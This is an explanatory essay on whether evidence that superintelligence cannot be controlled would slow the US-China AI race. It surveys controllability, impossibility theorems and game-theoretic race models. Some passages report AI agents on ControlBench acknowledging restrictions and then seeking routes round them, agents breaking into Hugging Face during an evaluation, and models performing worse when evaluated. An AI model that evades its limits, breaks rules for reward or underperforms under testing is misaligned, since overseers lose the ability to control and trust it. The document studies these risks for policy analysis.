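# Would evidence that advanced AI cannot be controlled slow the race to build it?

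## What is a negative finding about controllability, and what would count as slowing down?

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI). The most ambitious goal is artificial superintelligence, a system that would far outperform humans at almost every kind of economically useful thinking. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level general AI. President Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) collect such statements in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They doubt that China has joined a race to superintelligence, but they think enough American talk of one could push China to join.

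A race here means a competition in which being first is worth more than being second and competitors can move faster by being less cautious. The competitors know that the technology may be dangerous. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That general warning has not stopped anyone. Specific evidence that people cannot reliably control such systems may or may not have more effect.

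### Controllability

Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, correct and stop an AI system, even when it would otherwise act differently. That last condition distinguishes controllability from alignment, the effort to train systems to want, or at least tend, to do what people intend. *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) calls a system controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it is running, and if it stays useful when they do not need to. A system that behaves well on average may still carry on after people tell it to stop.

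Control comes in degrees. In *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the international standards bodies ISO and IEC place automated systems on a spectrum from no external control to direct control by a human or another external agent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) adds that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A company might lose track of one AI agent for an afternoon and still be able to shut down the whole service. Evidence that AI is "uncontrollable" therefore has to specify which system, who lacks control over it and how much control they lack.

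### Four kinds of negative finding

A negative finding is evidence that a system, or a class of systems, cannot be reliably controlled. The most sweeping kind is a mathematical impossibility result. In the best-known example, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues asked whether a checking program could decide, for every possible program and input, whether running that program on that input would harm people.

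Their proof builds on Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually halt or run for ever. If a perfect harm-checker existed, we could take any program and write a new one that first runs it in isolation and then carries out some harmful act. The new program would do harm exactly when the original halts, so the harm-checker would settle the halting question for every program. Turing proved that impossible, so no such checker can exist. To apply this theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world.

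The result is correct, but narrower than the paper's title suggests. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied the following month, in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers care about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Developers could also design an AI system not to run arbitrary subroutines, which removes the added assumption. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) argues that designing a system to always halt makes questions about its alignment decidable, though the answer may still be that it is misaligned. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves concede that approximate checks remain possible, with an error rate that can be very small but never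 zero.

Similar theorems keep appearing. The newest, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), considers what would change if the checker could consult an imaginary oracle that answers every halting question correctly. The oracle raises the limit of computation by exactly one level. Under such theorems, a cautious gatekeeper can still refuse every program it fails to certify, but it will be less useful because it will refuse some harmless programs along with the dangerous ones.

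A bad test result, by contrast, is concrete and modest in scope. Li and colleagues built ControlBench, a set of 900 tasks in six categories of risk, such as keeping unauthorised access to a computer system. Each task gives an AI agent (a system that plans and uses software tools by itself) an objective and an explicit limit, and the agent fails if it keeps pursuing the forbidden result. Agents running on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, failed 63% of the tasks. Two sets of add-on safeguards lowered the figure only to 58% and 59%. The agents often acknowledged the restriction and then looked for another route. The researchers picked high-risk tasks and wrote many of them with known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, so the 63% is not a failure rate for everyday use.

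Negative findings can also come from incidents outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Nobody can dismiss such an event as a laboratory artefact, but it is a single case, and a developer can blame the container the agents ran in instead of the model.

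Finally, a developer may fail to show that its system is safe. Developers usually try to show this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain was the first country to formally introduce the practice, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and it has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) criticizes a Google DeepMind safety case that the company had described as an inability case, meaning an argument that the model lacks the skills to do the harm in question. According to the paper, the reasoning relied on assumptions about oversight, which arguably makes it a control case, an argument that safeguards around the model would prevent the harm. The difference matters to a customer who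 builds the model into a product with weaker oversight, because the argument no longer covers that product.

A failed safety case shows that nobody has established that a system is safe, not that the system is dangerous. By that standard, there is already a negative finding about the whole field, and companies still release new models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the science, states that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds.

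### What gives a finding force

How much a finding should influence a competitor depends first on how certain it is. Theorems are certain about what they cover, but tests can err in either direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, and it warns that results before release often fail to predict behaviour afterwards. A clean result is therefore only weak evidence that a model can be controlled, and a competitor can respond to a bad one by arguing that the model will behave differently in real use.

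An ordinary fault in an AI system mostly hurts the company that built it, and rivals may even profit. Loss of control over a superintelligence would be a shared catastrophe, harming every competitor no matter who caused it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harm from such a disaster can exceed anything a state stands to gain by winning, so a model of the race has to allow for losses that large.

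A competitor will also ask whether the problem looks fixable. If its engineers expect to fix it within six weeks, halting the programme makes little sense to them, and they may be right. The scope of the finding matters as much. Evidence that one company's model cannot be controlled gives its rivals no reason to stop and some reason to hurry. If the evidence covers every system built in a certain way, it applies to all the companies building them.

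The last property is visibility. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers keep much of what they know about safety problems in training and results on internal tests undisclosed. If only one company knows about a negative finding, it would have to stop alone and lose ground to rivals who see no reason to follow. Governments face what the same report calls an "evidence dilemma," because they may act wrongly if they act early, but the harm may come first if they wait for proof.

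None of the four examples is strong in every respect. The theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues is certain, general, permanent and public, but a developer can learn almost nothing from it about the model on its servers. The Hugging Face break-in involved real systems, but a company can treat it as a fault in its test environment and fix that fault.

### From ignoring to abandoning

A competitor's lead is the time a rival behind it (the laggard) would need to reach the capability that the competitor in front (the frontrunner) has now. Most of the costly responses to a negative finding use up some of that lead. In rough order of cost, the responses are these:

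| Response | What the competitor does | What it risks or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Carries on as planned | Nothing at once |
| Conceal | Carries on and keeps the finding from outsiders | Penalties and lost trust if the finding gets out |
| Patch and continue | Repairs the particular fault and keeps to its schedule | Staff and computing time |
| Delay | Holds back one model or training run until it passes some check | Part of its lead |
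| Pause | Stops a whole class of work for a time, whatever others do | Perhaps all of its lead |
| Call for joint restraint | Offers to stop if rivals stop, and to let them check | Freedom to resume, and some secrecy |
| Abandon | Gives up that class of system for good | Whatever winning would have brought |

Joint restraint ranks that high only when the offer is genuine. Signing an open letter is easy, but it is much harder to accept verification, which means letting a rival check that one is keeping a promise, for example by inspecting one's computing centres. The public appeals of recent years fall at different points on the scale. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its October 2025 statement went further, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence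 until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it.

One possible response to such a finding is to speed up. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should race hard partly because control is difficult, since a large lead could give it time for safety work later. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes that the government will care about safety when the time comes and that China will do nothing in the meantime.

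### Slower release, slower training, slower progress

"Slowing down" can mean slower release, slower training or slower growth in capability, and a company can do the first, which is the easiest, without the others. Slower release keeps a finished model from the public, but the company may still use it internally. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering, so an unreleased model can still speed up work on its successor. Slower training means fewer, smaller or later training runs. This is harder for a company, but it need not slow capability much if researchers spend the time finding better methods. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run algorithmic improvements will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would weaken any restriction that applies only to chips.

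Slower progress means that capability itself grows more slowly than it otherwise would have. AI companies have begun to use the word "pacing" for slowing capability gains, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. Only slower progress addresses a finding that future systems will be beyond control. It is also the hardest of the three for outsiders to observe, because they can see a postponed launch but not the experiments a company chose not to run. Restraint by one developer does not slow the race if its rivals close the gap and keep going.

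### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, offers two simple models of the situation. Both use a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium because neither friend gains by switching shops alone. An equilibrium is stable, but it may not be the best outcome available.

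Let two developers, A and B, each choose between holding back and racing. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing either way, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where both race, although both would prefer the top left, where both hold back. Trust does not help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would hold back.

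Changing one number gives the trust dilemma, which game theorists also call the stag hunt. Racing against a restrained rival is now worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the winner would hold a system it cannot control:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A's best choice is to copy B, and there are two equilibria, joint restraint and a joint race. If *p* is the probability A assigns to B holding back, A expects 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is better once *p* exceeds one half. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence has this form, because the risks of war, loss of control and concentrated power would lead each state to hold back if it believed the other would. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*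 (2019) notes that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, so the stag hunt is the easier problem.

In both games, the two sides prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but real competitors may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calls a game Deadlock when racing is tempting and mutual racing also gives both sides a better outcome than mutual caution, so neither has a reason to seek an agreement. The experiment is designed so that a risk that builds up over the race and can wipe out a player's winnings turns the Deadlock into a dilemma. A negative finding might do the same among real competitors, and a stronger one might create a trust dilemma, but only by changing what they believe the outcomes are worth.

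There are two common, conflicting intuitions about whether a negative finding would slow the race. One is that nobody races to build what will destroy them. In Roussel and colleagues' formal version, when the expected catastrophe is bad enough, racing becomes "a suicide mission" for the laggard, and a state pauses out of self-interest. The other is that nobody stops while a rival continues. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made that objection to the 2025 superintelligence statement, warning that a one-sided halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Rendall and colleagues quote a harsher version from the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials who dread defeat enough might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. Such officials could believe a negative finding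 and still race.

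## When should bad news about control make a rational competitor stop?

A government that believes evidence that advanced AI cannot be controlled may still race, either recklessly or because it has weighed the odds correctly. The right choice depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, how large the winner's advantage is, and how much danger would remain if that government alone stopped. Several mathematical models relate these quantities for rational, self-interested competitors. Real people often don't behave that way, but the models can help identify what a finding would have to change before stopping makes sense.

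### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s*, its chosen safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

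Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The winner's advantage is therefore *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who builds the AI as long as it works, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, the teams usually differ so much in ability that skimping on safety gains them little. If µ is close to 0, the teams are about equally able, so a team can get ahead only by dropping precautions, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take none.

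Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for three states of knowledge. In one, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A laboratory could be in this position if it knew its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. Suppose such a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk ε of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*). With two teams and both µ and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses *s* = ½, and half of all such races end in disaster.

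In another version, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A strong team expects to win and gives up some of its advantage for safety, while a weak team takes more risk. With two teams and *e* = 1, each sets its safety at half its capability, so disasters happen mostly in races where every team is weak.

When all teams know each other's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. If the frontrunner's safety level is *s*, the runner-up must lower its own to just below *s* − Δ to overtake it. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so it stops trying to overtake once Δ is at least *es*. The highest safety level the frontrunner can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/*e*. This allows it to take full precautions if its lead is greater than *e*, but none if the two teams are tied.

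For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when the winner's advantage is smaller or skill matters more. More competitors usually make it more dangerous. Going from two teams to five raises the 50% in the top row to 80%. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win in a larger field.

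### Knowing the rival and knowing the danger

The model's best-known result is that the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. This result concerns information about who is ahead. Every team in the model already knows exactly how dangerous its project is, because *s* is the probability that the project goes well. The result therefore does not cover what happens when competitors learn that AI is harder to control than they thought, and it gives no reason to keep such findings quiet.

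We can add such news to the model ourselves. Suppose each unit of safety slows a team twice as much as everyone believed. The score becomes *c* − 2*s*, which ranks the teams as *c*/2 − *s* would, so the news has the same effect as halving µ. With two teams and *e* = 1, cutting µ from 1 to 0.5 raises the risk from 50% to 75% when the teams know nothing about capabilities, and from 67% to 83% in the other two cases. Bad news about control makes this race more dangerous because safety now slows teams more, while disaster is no worse than before.

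That is partly because, in the model, no team can decline to build, total safety is always achievable with some sacrifice, and a disaster is never worse than the most complete defeat. Later models relax these assumptions one at a time.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the original set-up but make the outcome uncertain, so a higher score only improves the odds of winning. They call the strength of that link decisiveness. In a highly decisive race, even a tiny lead determines the winner, as in the 2013 model, while in an indecisive one the weaker side can win by luck. More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting corners improves the odds of winning by more.

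Knowing a rival's capability can then help or harm. If two states learn that they are far apart, the laggard can ease off and the frontrunner can be careful, but if they learn that they are nearly level, both cut precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the harm outweighs the benefit only when decisiveness is high. They illustrate the harm of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missile production without showing what he had. The US Air Force privately concluded that the Soviets were far ahead, and the Americans built quickly in response. By 1961, when they learned of their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

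Another of their results is closer to the effect of a negative finding. They let the cost of a disaster differ between states, assuming that democracies mind casualties more than autocracies do. As the average cost rises, the expected safety of the race rises or stays the same, whatever the states know about each other's capabilities. But a state that fears disaster takes fewer precautions when racing a careless rival than when racing one that shares its fears, so if only one side takes a finding seriously, competition removes part of the safety benefit.

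Neither model lets a competitor wait until it understands the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds that choice. Two states gain knowledge over time, and at each step they can deploy the most powerful version of the technology they know how to build, deploy a weaker version that they understand better, or hold off. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 in a disaster, which is worse than losing because *e* is below 1.

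Here the danger of the technology does affect behaviour directly, and behaviour changes at certain thresholds. When a frontrunner is one step ahead of a laggard and *e* is 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version straight away if doing so carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the frontrunner uses the weaker version unless the laggard catches up. Above about 20%, both wait, and they use only the weaker, safer version if they draw level. The overall chance that the race ends in disaster is therefore lowest when the technology is either very safe or very dangerous.

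In this example, a finding that raises the known risk from 10% to 15% would make the race more dangerous without slowing it, while one that raises it from 15% to 25% would make both sides wait. Conversely, a safety improvement that lowers the risk from 25% to 15% can increase the overall danger, because both states may then deploy a system they had been holding back. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and they suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold partial safety advances until they are good enough to cut the risk substantially.

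In the model, a pause by the frontrunner can also have opposite effects, depending on who is behind it. Competitors who are far behind give up, and those who are level have less reason to cut corners on safety, but one slightly behind may see cutting corners as its only chance. When the winner's advantage is large and the laggard's older technology has a fair chance of working, a pause that lets the laggard catch up makes it more careful. A pause that gives a hopeless laggard a plausible chance of winning makes it less careful.

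These are best-case results, since Stafford and colleagues report the safest equilibrium whenever there are several. Waiting is also worthwhile in their model partly because a state that waits long enough masters the technology completely. They got broadly similar results from a model in which the technology never becomes completely safe, but even there, a given version of it becomes safer over time as knowledge grows. A finding that no amount of research will make superintelligence controllable would remove that reason to wait.

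### When pausing is one of the choices

Roussel and colleagues ask when a state should pause. Their model has four variables. The capability gap, Δ, is 0 when the two states are level and grows with the frontrunner's lead. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. The cost of losing control, *C*, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. *C* = 5 therefore means a catastrophe five times as bad as a safe win is good. Unlike the 2013 model, this one puts no upper limit on *C*. Technological uncertainty, σ, is described as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in the formulas one of the two states always wins, and σ only makes it less certain which. It is the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness.

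Each state either races or pauses. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. One that pauses runs no such risk, but gives up speed worth 0.15 on the scale that measures the capability gap. The 15% is a judgement somewhere in the middle of results from surveys of AI researchers, whose opinions Roussel and colleagues themselves call significantly uncertain. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but in data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters that severe. An earlier survey put the combined chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%.

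Four strategic situations follow:

- Harmony: both states pause, because racing offers too little to justify the danger.
- Preemption: both race, because each fears the rival's victory more than the catastrophe.
- Trust: the trust dilemma, in which each pauses only if it expects the other to.
- Subversion: the frontrunner pauses, and the laggard uses the opening to race.

Which one applies depends on *C* and on the gap. The table shows the boundaries that their formulas give when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1):

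| | Level rivals (Δ = 0) | Clear frontrunner (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Trust | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Does not occur | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Harmony | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

A lead of 0.2 is greater than the speed a state gives up by pausing, so the frontrunner still wins 62% of the time when it pauses and the laggard races. The frontrunner therefore loses little by pausing. But if it does pause, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing. The same evidence can therefore be enough to stop the frontrunner without stopping the laggard.

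When rivals are evenly matched, anything that lowers the stakes of winning makes a pause easier to reach. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the two boundaries drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about who will win also makes a pause easier to reach, because sprinting then does less to improve a competitor's chances. Doubling σ lowers the boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states' perception of *C* is rising. They point to the open letters of 2023, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since. This is good evidence of concern but weaker evidence about *C*, which is measured relative to the prize in the model. A government that has become more worried about AI may also have become more eager to win. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still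 dominates.

A state that pauses in their model keeps developing superintelligence with maximum safety and can still win, so two states that both pause are still competing to build one that works. The model covers a finding that racing is dangerous, but not a finding that nobody can control superintelligence however slowly they go.

### What stopping alone achieves

Roussel and colleagues hold the risk from racing at 15% and vary the cost. Evidence about controllability bears mainly on the risk, because competitors can use it to estimate how likely they are to lose control. A simplified example, which is not from any of these papers, shows what happens when that probability changes.

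Two equally capable rivals each decide whether to race or hold back. The winner takes everything, so a safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 0. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time. A racer that wins causes a catastrophe with probability *r*, which costs both sides *C*. A competitor that wins while holding back causes none. One side's expected payoffs are then:

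| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.9*rC* |
| **Race** | 0.9(1 − *r*) − 0.9*rC* | 0.5(1 − *r*) − *rC* |

If the rival holds back, holding back is the better reply when 0.5 is greater than 0.9(1 − *r*) − 0.9*rC*, which means *C* must exceed [0.9(1 − *r*) − 0.5] / (0.9*r*). At *r* = 15%, this threshold is (0.765 − 0.5) / 0.135, or about 2. Joint restraint is stable when *C* is above the threshold.

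If the rival races, holding back pays only when 0.1 − 0.9*rC* is greater than 0.5(1 − *r*) − *rC*, which means that *C* must exceed [0.5(1 − *r*) − 0.1] / 0.1*r*. At *r* = 15% that is (0.425 − 0.1) / 0.015, or about 22. The same arithmetic for other risks gives:

| Risk if a racer wins (*r*) | Joint restraint holds if *C* exceeds | Stopping alone pays if *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 75 |
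| 15% | 2 | 22 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 5 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |

These values of *C* are easier to judge as gambles. A leader for whom *C* is 2 would concede the race to a safe rival only if trying to win carried more than a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. For a leader whose *C* is 22, the threshold is about 4%. So at a 15% risk, a moderately cautious leader will keep to joint restraint, but only a very cautious one will stop while the rival carries on.

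The gap between the two columns is so wide because a competitor that stops alone removes only the risk it adds itself. At *r* = 15%, the chance of catastrophe is 15% if both race and 13.5% if one stops, because the remaining racer then wins nine times in ten. Stopping alone therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points and cuts the stopping competitor's chance of winning safely from 42.5% to 10%. If both stop, the 15% risk disappears and each still wins half the time.

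At *r* = 80%, a competitor does better by stopping alone, but for a different reason. Stopping still leaves a 72% chance of catastrophe, though it no longer lowers the competitor's chance of a safe win, which is 10% whether it races or holds back. Bad news makes a lone competitor stop mostly by reducing the value of winning, and much less by making the catastrophe look avoidable.

The example is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because it keeps *r* the same whether or not anyone is chasing the racer. In the 2013 model, the frontrunner takes more precautions as its lead grows, so a competitor that drops out also makes its rival safer. Without a pursuer, the frontrunner can take its time, which helps if the finding is that haste is the problem but may not lower *r* if the finding is that nobody knows how to control such a system at any speed.

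The example is too favorable to stopping alone in another respect, because it gives the cautious side a 10% chance of reaching superintelligence safely before the racer does. If a finding shows that no safe route exists, the cautious side has no such chance, and a lone racer always wins. Stopping alone then leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, while racing offers some chance of a prize. A purely self-interested competitor therefore does better by racing for any *r* below 100%, however large *C* is. Unless it makes disaster practically certain, such a finding gives a competitor less reason to stop alone than a finding about haste would, but it strengthens the case for stopping together.

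### Is the race self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman think the case for stopping together is already overwhelming. They argue from an assumption made by people who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. But a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's capabilities jumped suddenly, because otherwise rivals would keep pace or intervene in time. A sudden jump would leave the least time to develop methods of control, and a race diverts effort away from developing them.

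Winning brings other dangers. Nuclear-armed rivals that expected to lose their deterrent would have a motive to attack the project before it was finished. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming power at home as abroad, which Katzke and Futerman regard as a threat to the democracy that the race was meant to protect. If they are right, whatever makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes it more likely to escape control and more damaging if it does, so the models above are mistaken in treating the prize and the danger as separate quantities.

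The trust dilemma they describe takes little trust to resolve. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races against a restrained rival gets 2, and the restrained rival gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice if a state thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will hold back, so checks on cheating would not have to be perfect. These payoffs are only illustrative, however, and the threshold is low because they make mutual restraint ten times as good as a mutual race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), concludes more cautiously that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

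Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, called the development of human-level general AI a "suicide race" at a technology conference in Lisbon in 2024, as reported in Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*. He said that whoever builds it first will lose control to the machines. In his essay *The Hopium Wars*, he criticizes the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies secures a clear lead in powerful AI. If the United States races China for that lead, he argues, "the only winners will be machines".

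In the example above, this amounts to setting *r* at 100%. Racing can then never produce a safe win, so a rational competitor has no reason to race, whatever its rival does. Tegmark told the conference that he therefore expected the United States and China to step in and ensure safety standards. That follows if both governments share his estimate of the risk.

Rivals may disagree about the risk, and one optimist can keep the race going. Suppose both think a catastrophe would be three times as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 3), but one puts *r* at 40% and the other at 5%. The optimist races whatever its rival does, because at 5% even joint restraint is worthwhile only if *C* is at least about 8. The pessimist would hold back if the optimist did, but it knows the optimist will race, and at 40% stopping alone is worthwhile only if *C* exceeds 5. So the pessimist races too, although it expects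 a 40% chance of disaster. Rendall and colleagues make a related point about the "unilateralist's curse": when many actors can each take a dangerous step and they disagree about the danger, the least cautious one determines the outcome.

Competitors can also agree on the risk of losing control but disagree about how bad it would be. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine officials who would accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Those officials have a *C* of at most 9 on the scale used here, which is high enough for them to keep to joint restraint at any risk in the table from 15% upwards, but not to stop alone at 15%.

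A more serious difficulty is that leaders may see losing the race as nearly ruinous. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 10% chance that it will lose control. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than a lost-control catastrophe. The United States then builds, because 10% is the lower risk. A negative finding that raised its estimate of losing control to 25% would reverse the decision, as would anything that brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%. But if American leaders were sure that China would build one, no risk short of certainty would stop them.

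The worked example gives a similar answer. If defeat is exactly as bad as catastrophe, the only good outcome is to win safely, so *C* drops out of the calculation and a competitor compares only its chances of winning safely. Against a restrained rival, it has a 50% chance if it holds back and a 0.9(1 − *r*) chance if it races, so it races unless *r* is above 44%. Against a racing rival, it stops only if *r* is above 80%. Telling this competitor that the catastrophe would be worse than it had thought won't change its decision, because it already treats losing as equally bad.

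A government that equates defeat with ruin might still accept a ban on anyone building superintelligence. In the example, restraint ends with somebody winning, and such a government has a 50% chance of losing. Under a ban that held, neither side would be defeated, so the fear of defeat that drives it to race would also give it a reason to want the ban, if it believed its rival would comply.

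## Why might rivals who both accept the finding still fail to stop?

Two rivals may both accept that nobody can reliably control superintelligence, and both prefer a ban to a race, but still race because each would have to rely on the other's promise for years. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which two sides fail to reach a deal they both want because at least one would later gain by breaking it.

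One possible explanation comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when fighting destroys things that both sides value. In an example from *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville. If each side's losses from a war would equal a tenth of the prize, Strongland can expect a net 70% of the prize from fighting and Weakville 10%. Both would therefore do better with any peaceful split that gives Strongland between 70% and 90%. According to Fearon, rational states miss such bargains mainly because they hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, or because they cannot commit to keeping the bargain.

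The inability to make binding promises matters most when power is shifting. Suppose Weakville has a 20% chance of defeating Strongland today but expects that chance to fall to 5% in five years. Strongland can promise to respect today's split, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is stronger. Weakville may therefore prefer to fight now.

Superintelligence would cause an extreme shift in power. A state about to build it could promise to share the benefits, but if the system worked, no rival could enforce that promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that this creates a significant risk that rivals will attack the leading state before it finishes. A promise to stop has a similar weakness, because a state that secretly resumed work and won the race would no longer have to fear punishment.

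If both sides were certain that the winner would lose control of its AI, neither would have a reason to cheat. The commitment problem remains if the finding leaves some chance that the winner could keep control. A government may accept that the risk of disaster is 40%, or that nobody can control such a system today, and still suspect that its rival will secretly find a way to control one.

### When caution looks like preparation

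Even a state that has no wish to cheat may alarm its rival. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, examined situations in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. The others respond in kind, and according to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, states with compatible goals can end up at war this way. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether others can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other:

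| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell them apart** | Most dangerous: every precaution looks like a threat, and waiting is risky | States alarm each other, but each can protect itself at moderate cost |
| **Others can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can show their intentions, but an aggressor is hard to stop | Safest: states can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

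In AI research, attack has the advantage if the first state to build superintelligence could disarm the others before they caught up. People who want to race usually assume it could. A finding that nobody can control such a system weakens that assumption, because a state would struggle to attack its rivals with a weapon it cannot direct.

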